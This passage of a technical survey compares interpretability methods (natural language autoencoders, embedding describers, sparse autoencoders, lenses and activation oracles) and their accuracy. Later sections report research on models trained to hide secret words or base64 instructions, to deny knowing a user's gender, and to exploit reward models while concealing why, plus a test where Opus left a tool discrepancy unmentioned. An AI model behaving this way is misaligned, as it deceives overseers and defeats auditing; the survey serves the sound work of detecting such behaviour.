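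These percentages are too low because the test succeeded only 28% of the time in a control with a topic known to be in the vector. If it detected specific claims at the same rate, the true figure at the 0.05 threshold would still be only about 7.5%.

Changing all the specifics at once has a much larger effect. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, replacing every name, number and quotation lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the general content and keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.07. About 90% of the original specifics were false. The larger effect is compatible with Dingeto's result if the specifics repeat one another. Much of the drop may also have come from changing the quotation of the text's final token.

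### How a false description can rebuild the vector

The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B that altered Claude's warm-start summaries show how little truth reconstruction requires. A describer that started from deliberately false summaries ended with almost the same FVE as the normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. It gave partial credit and skipped claims it couldn't check. These are the average scores:

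| Warm start | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% |

One test text recommended doing a manual exercise after a set on a squat machine, and broke off partway through the word "exercise". The normal describer wrote about marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people. The describer with the false start wrote about a book on exercise programmes. Both correctly gave the last token as "exer".

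Training removes falsehoods that don't help the reconstructor, such as the praise of Carthage that Claude added to its summaries. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. By the end of training, only two in 1,000 did, and neither praised it.

Training doesn't remove a false claim if the claim varies with the vector. Suppose a describer can tell that a vector concerns a Korean king but not which one, and always writes "Jungjong". The name is usually wrong, but the reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it learns to turn "Jungjong" into the average vector for Korean kings. If the describer wrote "a Korean king" instead, the reconstructor would learn to produce the same average, so the reward would be the same.

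Lek and colleagues give the general formula. When all vectors have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach on a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations for which the describer writes z. Suppose it writes z equally often for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a length of 0.95, so the lowest possible error is about 0.10. The result depends on which vectors share a description. The meaning of the description doesn't enter into it.

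The final token matters so much partly because of what the vector encodes and partly because of the warm start, for which Anthropic instructed Claude to end each summary with an account of the last token. The trained describers still do this. In an experiment with Gemma 3 12B, removing the first two paragraphs of a description hardly affected reconstruction, but removing the last paragraph made it much worse. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A describer could therefore get much of its reward by describing the end of the input correctly, even if it invented the rest.

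In an informal follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B, the warm start trained the describer to quote the last 64 tokens of the input instead of summarising it. Given the true tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81, but the describer was bad at recovering them, so the full round trip reached only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, the same as a normal run trained alongside it. The describer had learned to write imitations of the input. For a passage by Aristophanes on how cities learn from their enemies, it produced a passage about friendship in the same antique style, ending with the correct words "better for".

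The describer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, as Denamganaï's proof allows. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A second reconstructor that had never trained with the describer could make little use of that wording, but it still used the true claims. These were toy models, so the result doesn't show how common such codes are in large ones.

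### Why the trends differ

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which they take as some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage false claims. In another study, on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by almost two-thirds, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Mostly pretraining-like text, with about 5% from chat models | 20,000 web documents |
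| Maximum length of a description | About 500 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, with partial credit |
| Final FVE | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The studies used different judges, so it is unwise to compare 64% with 7.6%. The choice of judge explains the different trends less convincingly, because each study used the same judge throughout training. The small number of documents may have contributed to the decline on Qwen, since Anthropic's configuration for that model used five times as many. But Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B with Anthropic's settings and also found that unsupported claims became more common, by up to 11 percentage points.

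The size of the target model seems a more likely explanation. Among the released autoencoders, which all had the same judge, those for the two largest models had the lowest error rates. Opus 4.6 is presumably much more capable than any of these models, and its describer began as a copy of it. To test this explanation, someone would have to apply one judge to successive versions of both autoencoders. Outside researchers can't do this because Anthropic released autoencoders only for open models.

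Lek and colleagues also tested whether the reward causes the false descriptions by trying a different one, called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the vector, and has to remove the noise. The describer gets a higher reward when its description makes the noise easier to remove, averaged over many noise levels.

Suppose a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four vectors, but the remaining two average to zero, so the ordinary reward is no higher than for an empty description. If the reconstructor also has a noisy copy of the vector, it can use the word "horizontal" to choose the right one, so the description increases the reward.

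Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as ordinary ones, and their rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start. For Gemma 3 12B, 61% of claims were unsupported, compared with 78% for the ordinary autoencoder that Lek and colleagues trained. This suggests that the ordinary reward is partly responsible for the increase in unsupported claims, although they caution that the runs also differed in other ways. A rate of 61% is still very high, and the new reward doesn't require claims to be true.

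### Arithmetic within a single forward pass

Accurate descriptions would be most valuable for reasoning that a model never writes down. To test descriptions of such reasoning, researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B answer about 900 school mathematics competition problems without writing any working first. They then used the released autoencoder for each model to describe its activation at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each description revealed the method, the intermediate values and the answer.

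Most descriptions mixed relevant steps with irrelevant methods and numbers, and few showed a coherent line of reasoning. A few looked very good. For example, Gemma correctly gave 2 as the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description contained the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer.

Even a coherent description may not show how the model got its answer. For a question about the number of diagonals in an octagon, one description gave the standard formula and the correct answer, 20. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have memorized the answer and associated the formula with it. The describer may also have recovered the gist of the problem and the answer, then worked out the steps itself. Bazzani and Mossing's mathematical test has the same weakness, because its judge looks for a method that is plausible given the problem and the answer.

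Wrong answers are a better test, since a describer can't easily reconstruct a mistake by solving the problem correctly. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and only two of the descriptions explained the mistake fairly clearly. One problem was to find the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers removed this from the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, it answered 6.

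This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without the description. Steering was also a poor test. On the 65 most promising problems, steering with an edit to the problem's own description corrected 11 answers, and steering with the vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation in almost any direction seems to have worked about as well.

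The rebuilt vectors were too inaccurate to settle the matter. Qwen solved 39 of the easiest problems, and for 29 of these the rebuilt vector was further from the original than one fixed vector used for every problem. Much of this error was the same across problems, and after correcting for that shared part, most of the rebuilt vectors were closer to the originals than the fixed vector was. The results may well be better for stronger models, which can do more arithmetic without writing it down.

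### Rewarding true claims

An obvious remedy is to reward the describer for being right. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare descriptions with the input text and with four sampled continuations of it, and give each description a score s from 1 to 9. They then added

β(s − 5)/4

to the usual reward, with β set so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in the total. After 50 steps of this at the end of normal training, the descriptions' claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The main cost was that the describer became less likely to report a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations.

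Using the same approach throughout training worked badly, because the describer avoided false claims by making vaguer ones. One text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary describer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The describer trained for accuracy called it an academic event, probably at a university, which is true but much less informative. The later 50-step version also made descriptions slightly vaguer, even though its scoring instructions give vague statements almost no credit.

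A preliminary experiment on Qwen3.6-27B used a simpler check, the share of names and numbers in a description that appear in the input text. Adding this check to the reward raised the share from 12% to 42% over 800 steps, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. If this result holds up, reconstruction works as well with true names as with false ones. But the evidence comes from one model, and the check only looks for matching strings, so "Jake is alive" would pass even if the text reported Jake's death.

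Dingeto tried to reward grounding and had less success. The describer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto instead trained the target model so that a probe could read chosen facts from its activations. In a small pretrained model, a new describer then stated these facts correctly about 45% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. This method requires access to the target model's training and deciding in advance which facts matter.

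*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. One rebuilds the input text from an activation, and the other, which has no access to the activation, answers questions about the rebuilt text, so a reader can inspect that text to see what an answer is based on. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 more of the details than the strongest earlier method. But because it is designed to reconstruct the input text, it offers little help with anything the target model inferred but did not read.

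### Claims about the model's thinking

None of these error rates covers the claims auditors care about most, which are about what is happening inside the model. Nobody has measured how often a statement such as "the model suspects a test" is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results apply only to claims about the input text. Lek and colleagues used a judge that ignored claims about hidden computation, and in Bazzani and Mossing's scoring, claims about the model's inner state neither raise nor lower the score.

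Claims about a model's thinking could be false less often than claims about the text, because they are often broad, and broad claims are more accurate. A late-layer activation also has to help produce the next word, so it may encode the model's current aim more strongly than a name from three paragraphs earlier.

The error rate could also be higher, because the describer learned to write about a model's thinking from guesses by Claude, which never had access to the activations. Rewarding accuracy could even mislead readers. If a description gets every fact about the text right, readers will trust its account of the model's motives more, even though the reward did nothing to make that account more accurate.

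A description can be right about the text without being faithful to the vector. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts from Qwen's activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, which suggests that the activations lack many of the specifics. A describer may therefore name the right king by luck. Conversely, if the target model represents its input incorrectly, a faithful description will contain a false claim about the text.

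Šekrst and Geld draw a parallel with human psychology, where people's explanations of their own behaviour can differ from the process that produced it, even when they remember the circumstances perfectly.

For now, each claim about a model's thinking needs its own evidence. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Opus had noticed the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

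They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Opus processed the problem, and it outweighed the feature for numbers ending in 92 when Opus gave its answer. This supports the claim that Opus had calculated the answer beforehand. Only the descriptions support the conclusion that it had not planned to deceive.

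## Describing embeddings of films, proteins and document collections

Most of the vectors discussed so far came from inside a language model, usually at a single token. Many others represent a whole item, such as a film or a news headline, and some come from systems that don't process language. A copy of such a system can't describe its vectors in words, so researchers have to train a language model to read them or show it examples.

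A language model that describes an item's embedding may also draw on the item's name and records. For example, a protein model receives only a chain of amino acids, but the describer may also get the protein's name and function from a database. Its description can then be accurate about the protein but wrong about what the embedding encodes. Some of these descriptions are still easier to check than claims about a model's internal processing, because items often come with data that no language model produced, such as ratings or clicks.

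### An adapter for films and viewers

Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, taught PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to describe vectors based on MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million film ratings. They used two kinds of embedding. A film's semantic embedding is an average of the vectors that a text encoder produces from plot descriptions and reviews. A user's behavioural embedding comes from ratings alone. An algorithm gives each user a vector u and each film a vector m, chosen so that their product predicts the rating:

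predicted rating = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + …

With invented numbers, a user at (2, −1) should give a rating of 4 to a film at (1.5, −1) and a rating of 1 to a film at (1, 1). This procedure does not ensure that the coordinates have a meaning anyone could name.

To get an embedding into the language model, the researchers added an adapter, a two-layer network that converts it into a vector of the kind the model uses for words. This vector replaces the film's title in a prompt such as "Write a long summary of the movie". They trained the adapter alone for 20,000 steps and then the whole model for 300,000. Training the adapter first helped in a toy task where the model had to output "one" for (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). The model learned the task in under 1,000 steps this way, but when they trained everything at once, it still gave the same word for both inputs after 100,000 steps.

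A larger model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the training texts. It received each film's title and completed 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review or comparing two films. The describer had to produce the same text from the embedding without the title. For users, PaLM 2-L received five films a person had rated highly and five they had rated poorly, and described such a person in ten bullet points.

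The describer therefore learns PaLM 2-L's account of a film, which isn't always right. In one sample training text, the hero of *Man Hunt* (1941) is hired to kill a high-ranking Nazi, succeeds, and eventually returns to his wife. In the actual film, nobody hires him, his target is Hitler, and a guard stops him before he can take the shot. PaLM 2-L also seems to have written the plot descriptions and reviews behind the semantic embeddings. If so, a description could match its vector perfectly while both were wrong about the film.

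### Two measures of consistency

Tennenholtz and colleagues check descriptions in two ways besides asking people. Semantic consistency runs the description back through the text encoder and compares the result with the original embedding w:

semantic consistency = cos(encoder(description), w)

This resembles the round trip in a natural language autoencoder, but the encoder is fixed, so it and the describer can't develop a private code. Average scores on the 24 tasks ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. These may be less impressive than they look, because the table of results has no baseline for descriptions of unrelated films, and text encoders often give unrelated texts fairly similar vectors. On the task of listing similarities between two films, the score was 0.86, but human raters gave the answers only 0.37 out of 1 for agreement with the plots. That was the worst case, and on most tasks the raters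 gave 0.8 or more.

Behavioural consistency tests whether a description predicts what people like. A program ranks films by how well they fit a user's generated profile, and the researchers compare that ranking with the user's real ratings. This is the better check, because the ratings don't depend on a language model. But a vague profile such as "enjoys acclaimed dramas" may predict almost anyone's ratings fairly well. A good control would be to replace each user's profile with somebody else's and measure how much the agreement falls.

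Human ratings are a limited test of whether a generated text is faithful to the vector. In a second experiment, on clothing and jewellery sold by Amazon, raters judged how well positive reviews agreed with the product's description. The describer's invented reviews scored 0.92, compared with 0.76 for real customers' reviews. Real customers write about odd things, so a text that sounds more typical than a real review is plausible but not necessarily faithful.

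### A film that doesn't exist

One reason to describe embeddings is to explore gaps between items, such as a point where a company predicts a large audience but no film exists. Tennenholtz and colleagues tried this by averaging the embedding of *Forrest Gump* with those of other films. A midpoint has no plot or reviews to provide a true description, so we can only test whether the describer's answer fits the vector.

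Their describer's texts were more consistent with the midpoints than texts by PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, but those models had only written examples to work from and no access to the embedding space. A harder comparison would be with a description of just one of the two films. If both embeddings have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the midpoint's similarity to either one is

√((1 + c)/2)

When c is 0.8, this comes to 0.95. A describer that ignored *Forrest Gump* and described the other film perfectly could therefore score 0.95 for semantic consistency. It would have to score higher than that to show that it had described the blend.

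The researchers also shifted users' embeddings in directions associated with tags such as "funny". Behavioural consistency rose with the size of the shift. They suggest that extreme tastes are easier to predict, since someone who likes only comedies will rank films in an obvious order. If so, the scores rose because the test became easier, not because the descriptions improved.

### Labelling the features of a protein model

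In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a model that learns about proteins by predicting hidden amino acids in their sequences. They used the smallest version, which represents each amino acid with 320 numbers at each layer, and trained SAEs to turn these into 10,240 features.

They first compared the features with Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features clearly matched an annotated concept, such as a type of binding site, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights, no features matched these biological concepts, although hundreds matched single amino acids. This comparison therefore separated trained from random networks much more clearly than Heap and colleagues' fuzzing scores did.

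But fewer than 20% of features matched any concept in the database. To label more of them, Simon and Zou adapted the example-based pipeline and tried it on 1,200 features. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a table of about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, including none. The table gave each protein's Swiss-Prot record, its highest activation, and the amino acids on which the feature fired. Claude then wrote a description of the feature and a one-sentence summary.

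As a test of the description, Claude used it to predict the highest activation in each of a separate set of proteins, given their records but not their activations. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, which is a good result for unseen proteins. But each prediction is a single number for a whole protein, so a description could be wrong about which amino acids matter and still get a perfect score.

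### Hypotheses about document collections

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) labelled SAE features of embeddings of scientific abstracts. Social scientists often want to know what in a text is associated with an outcome, such as what kinds of headlines get the most clicks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use labels like these to propose answers, with a three-step method called HypotheSAEs.

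1. Turn each document into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train an SAE on the embeddings, with about a thousand features.
2. Fit a regression that keeps only the features most useful for predicting the outcome, usually 20.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that strongly activate a feature and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what sets them apart. Repeat this to get three labels, and keep the one that best separates 200 such texts when GPT-4o-mini applies it.

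The second step shows that a feature predicts the outcome, but the researcher ends up with a label. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the change from feature to label can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have the feature (or fit the label) and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (share of texts without the feature or without the label, whichever is lower)

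Suppose headlines with a feature beat their rivals 70% of the time and other headlines do so 50% of the time, so S is 0.2. The feature and its label each apply to 5% of headlines. If the label's precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and the label must make a difference of at least 0.09. If both are 0.7, δ is about 0.32 and the formula doesn't guarantee any difference.

Most labels are probably not accurate enough for this guarantee to be much use, so the test on new data matters more. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fit each label, then used a regression to test whether the labels still predicted the outcome. The outcomes were clicks on headlines, stars in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Of 60 labels, 45 were significant after a correction for multiple tests, compared with at most 24 for any of three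 rival methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Each headline label predicted clicks only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.58, but all 20 together reached 0.69.

The method is also cheap, because it uses the language model only on the selected features. The Congress analysis cost $1.29, while two methods that rely on language models throughout cost $11 and $70 on a smaller sample.

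Labels can still be slightly inaccurate. In a test with five known topics in Wikipedia articles, the method found two exactly, and the other three labels were too narrow or too broad. For example, one label described highways in New York State, but the real topic covered roads across the Northeast. A label may also predict an outcome only because both depend on something else, such as the year of a speech. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that researchers can account for such factors when they select features.

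### Labels that repeat the record

Suppose an ESM-2 feature activates on a short pattern of amino acids. Most glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, contain the pattern, but so do some unrelated proteins. The describer finds "glycosyltransferase" in nearly every record and uses it as the label, so the label describes a family of proteins instead of the pattern.

Simon and Zou's test would probably not catch this, because Claude has the records of the new proteins too. It can look for the word "glycosyltransferase", predict a high activation, and usually be right. The test would be much harder with glycosyltransferases that lack the pattern and unrelated proteins that have it.

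One of their own features may be an example of this. Claude's label emphasises glycosyltransferases that use a particular kind of sugar compound, but for most of the proteins that activate the feature, the only evidence is text in their records, which mark no binding sites. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked where this text came from and whether the proteins simply had similar sequences.

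Sometimes a feature detects a pattern that is missing from a protein's database record. One such feature activates on an amino acid in the Nudix box, a pattern found in a family of enzymes. The pattern is annotated in Swiss-Prot for all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature, and a second database lists it for the remaining protein. ESM-2 never had access to either database, so this is good evidence that the feature detects the Nudix box. The reviewers reasonably asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would have found the missing annotation.

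Of the three designs, HypotheSAEs is the most likely to catch a borrowed label. GPT-4o-mini has to tell strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones, and it sees only the texts, with no separate record of what they are about. The held-out test alone would not be enough, because a label such as "criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy" would predict Democratic speeches whatever the feature responded to, and GPT-4o knows enough about American politics to suggest it. Such a label would be fine for someone studying Congress, but it would be a false description of the vector.

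The film measures are more mixed. Behavioural consistency would detect a user profile that repeats a stereotype if the stereotype predicts that user's ratings badly. Semantic consistency is a weaker check. A film's semantic embedding comes from text about the film, so if the describer recognises the film and recites its plot from memory, the result will usually fit the vector.

Biologists can also label features without a language model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) does this for Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, by testing which categories in five databases each feature matches. This avoids invented descriptions, but only 52.4% of the active features matched any category.

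Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the describer and used the database to check it. They studied Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each feature from stretches of protein with the activating amino acids highlighted and nearby Swiss-Prot annotations included. The researchers then tested separately whether the label named the right amino acid and whether it named the right context, such as a site that binds zinc. For a label about cysteines at zinc sites, the second test is

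enrichment = (share of activating cysteines at zinc sites) / (share of all cysteines at zinc sites)

Dividing by the share for all amino acids would be too lenient. Cysteine is common at zinc sites, so even a feature that fired on random cysteines would appear to detect zinc.

All 17 labels named the right amino acid, as expected, since Claude could see it. The context given in the label passed in 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could test. It passed for nine of the ten features that fired on their amino acid only in particular places, but for only two of the six that also fired weakly on many other occurrences of it. One would expect this pattern if Claude had copied the context from annotations beside the strongest examples. The numbers are small, and a failed test doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because some contexts are too rare to test well.

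These 17 were also the more promising features from a panel of 141, having passed an earlier test in which Claude tried to pick out which of five stretches of protein didn't activate the feature. Across the whole panel, Claude was right 34% of the time, and a simple rule that used only the highlighted amino acids was right 36%. The protein names and annotations apparently gave Claude no advantage. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing an odd one out that has the same highlighted amino acids as the others, which would force the judge to use the context.

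## Comparison with probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders and direct questioning

Describers are among the most resource-intensive ways to find out what a model is computing. Someone who suspects that a chatbot can tell a safety test from real use could train a probe on examples of both, or ask the chatbot. A describer is worth the extra resources if it finds things that less demanding methods miss, or finds the same things with less work.

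### Five differences

The table compares eight methods on five points. It estimates compute as the number of multiplications needed to read one activation of 4,096 numbers, excluding training and producing the activation. The estimates assume a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an SAE with 131,000 features, language models with 8 billion parameters, and a question and answer totaling 40 tokens.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Output | What the method can add | Cost | Link to cause |
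|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One property, with labelled examples | A score | Very little | 4,000 | None |
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of tokens | Very little | 0.5 billion | Ignores later layers |
| J-lens | Sample texts | A ranked list of tokens | Very little | 0.5 billion | Uses average effects on later layers |
| LatentLens | A collection of texts | Texts from the collection | Details that are true only of the stored text | One search | None |
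| SAE | Training texts and labels | A few labelled features | Mistakes in the labels | 0.5 billion | Researchers can suppress a feature |
| Activation Oracle | A question | An answer | Anything the oracle knows or the question suggests | 300 billion | None |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training texts | Several paragraphs | Anything the describer knows | 4 trillion | Researchers can steer with an edited description |
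| Asking the model | A question | An answer | Later inferences, and lies | 300 billion | None |

A description from an autoencoder takes about a billion times as much arithmetic as a probe's score, but nobody has to decide what to look for. An unprompted claim is also better evidence than an answer to a question, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue. If someone asks an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, the question itself can suggest that answer.

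SAEs also work without a question, but their set of features is fixed. A concept that rarely appears in the SAE's training data may never get a feature. Lists of tokens or features also lose the relations between things. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" could easily produce the same list of words, so a reader would need a sentence to know who lent the book.

Because a describer writes free-form sentences, it can also invent things. A probe is a weighted sum, so it can't add facts about geography. It can still mislead by tracking something correlated with the property, such as prompt length. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs and probes presumably have less capacity to hallucinate. They also point out that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the describer to write a given sentence. However, a describer may be able to read information that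 the activation encodes nonlinearly, which linear probes and SAEs can miss.

None of these methods' outputs is enough to establish what caused a model's answer. SAE features are the easiest to test, because researchers can suppress one and see whether the answer changes, but their labels are a poor guide to which one to suppress. In an experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer when the researchers steered against it. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked related to blue from the tokens they promoted, but closer inspection showed that one of them was not specific to blue.

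### Reading an activation through a lens

In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to these methods, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that people can partly interpret and that may be causally relevant. The oldest of the three in the table, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and converts it directly into token scores. Leaving out some rescaling, this is

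scores = W · h

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last vector into scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did the same thing with feature directions when they listed the tokens that a feature promotes.

This works best in late layers, where the activation is already close to its final form. In earlier layers, the list is often meaningless because the remaining layers will still change the activation a lot.

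The J-lens corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to find the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". They measured how a small change to an activation at a given layer changes the final vector, and averaged the results over many tokens. This gives one matrix J for each layer, and the scores become

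scores = W · J · h

In an invented model with two numbers per activation, "Dallas" has the output vector (1, 0) and "Austin" has (0, 1). A middle-layer activation is (1, 0), and the later layers typically swap the coordinates. The logit lens gives "Dallas" a score of 1 and "Austin" a score of 0. The J-lens applies the swap first, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so "Austin" gets 1 and "Dallas" gets 0.

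The J-lens is more closely tied to causation than the other lenses because J comes from measured effects on the output. But J is an average effect, which may not match what the later layers do with a particular input. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements from some tokens also corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it takes no more computation to use.

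Both of these lenses can return only single tokens. LatentLens, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) developed to study how language models process images, returns whole phrases without generating them. Many models that accept images convert each image patch into a vector and pass it to an ordinary language model as if it were a word. LatentLens describes such a vector in three steps.

1. Run a large collection of sentences through the language model and store the vector of every token at several layers.
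2. Compare the image patch's vector with all the stored vectors by cosine similarity.
3. Return the sentences that the closest vectors came from, with the matching word marked.

For a patch showing part of a tall building, the closest match was the word "stories" in "building with many stories". Krojer and colleagues used about 3 million image captions. Preparing them took about 13 hours for each language model and 26 gigabytes of storage, but a search then took 29 milliseconds per image. Using 1 per cent of the captions worked nearly as well.

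The LatentLens paper compared three lenses on the vectors that represent image patches in 15 models. For each patch, GPT-5 saw the image with the patch outlined, along with the five best matches from each lens. A patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one of the five to be related to the image. On average, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a lens that compares the patch with the model's input vectors for single tokens. So patches that looked meaningless through the logit lens often had a clear meaning, and a failure with one lens is weak evidence that a vector contains nothing readable.

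The 68% figure is generous because a match could pass if it was only conceptually related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 received only the matching words, because whole captions distracted it, so the test doesn't measure whether the rest of a caption was accurate.

LatentLens returns sentences from an existing collection, so it can't compose a false one, but it can return one that doesn't fit. For example, a patch showing the clock on a brick tower might bring up the caption "stone tower with gold clocks", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the vector encodes stone. But the reader knows that the caption describes another picture, and can check whether the other matches also mention stone. An autoencoder's description doesn't indicate that some of its details may not be encoded in the vector.

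### Models that keep a secret

The best-known direct comparison between an oracle and other methods uses models with secrets. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of model that other researchers had built in 2025:

- Taboo: 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word without ever using it.
- User gender: copies of Gemma 2 9B trained to answer as if the user were a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender.
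- Hidden constraints: a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that receives an extra instruction in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but doesn't reveal it.

The target models received prompts designed to elicit the secret, and gave harmless replies. The oracle received one direct question and the activations from the whole prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracle's accuracy with scores from the study that introduced the models. The researchers in that earlier study tried five methods that use a model's internals, including the logit lens, SAEs and steering, and five that use only text. They hand-tuned a procedure of one to four steps for each task.

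| Task | Oracle | Best earlier method using internals |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 21% | 4% (logit lens) |
| Hidden constraints | 59% | 52% (logit lens) |

On user gender, the oracle also beat the best earlier method that used internals, which was based on SAEs.

The oracle's clearest advantage is on Taboo, though it still missed the word about four times in five. These scores depend heavily on the set-up. In a later study, oracles recovered 93% of secret words from a different set of models when the activations included the model's hints. Karvonen and colleagues themselves found that activations from a single token could work better on Taboo than those from the whole prompt.

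Text-only methods did surprisingly well. The strongest had the model write the user's next message, starting from words such as "The secret is". Presumably the models had learned to keep the secret in their own replies but not when writing the user's. The oracle, which reads activations, matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks but did worse on the third.

The oracle's main advantage may be convenience, since it needed one question where the earlier methods needed a procedure for each task. But the models are unusually easy targets because training changed only one or two things about each, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that ordinary training changes a model in far more ways.

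### What fine-tuning changed

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle can help discover how fine-tuning has changed a model. They made six models by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary conversation, to make the change less obvious.

A language model acting as an auditing agent had to work out what was different about each fine-tuned model. In the earlier method, the agent received the output of the Activation Difference Lens. This lens takes the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompt, patches it into a second prompt, and uses it to steer the model. The lens works best when the steering is almost strong enough to make the text incoherent, and finding the right strength took about 100 trial runs. Karvonen and colleagues gave the same differences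 to an oracle with a fixed question: "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, slightly better than text-only methods. The agent scored 2 for identifying the subject of the training data, such as risky finance. To score higher, it had to report that the model was misaligned or that something was wrong with it. But five of the six models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little else to find. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the two methods work equally well. The oracle's advantage is again that it needed no tuning.

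### A planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit reward models, the networks that score a model's replies during training.

The model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

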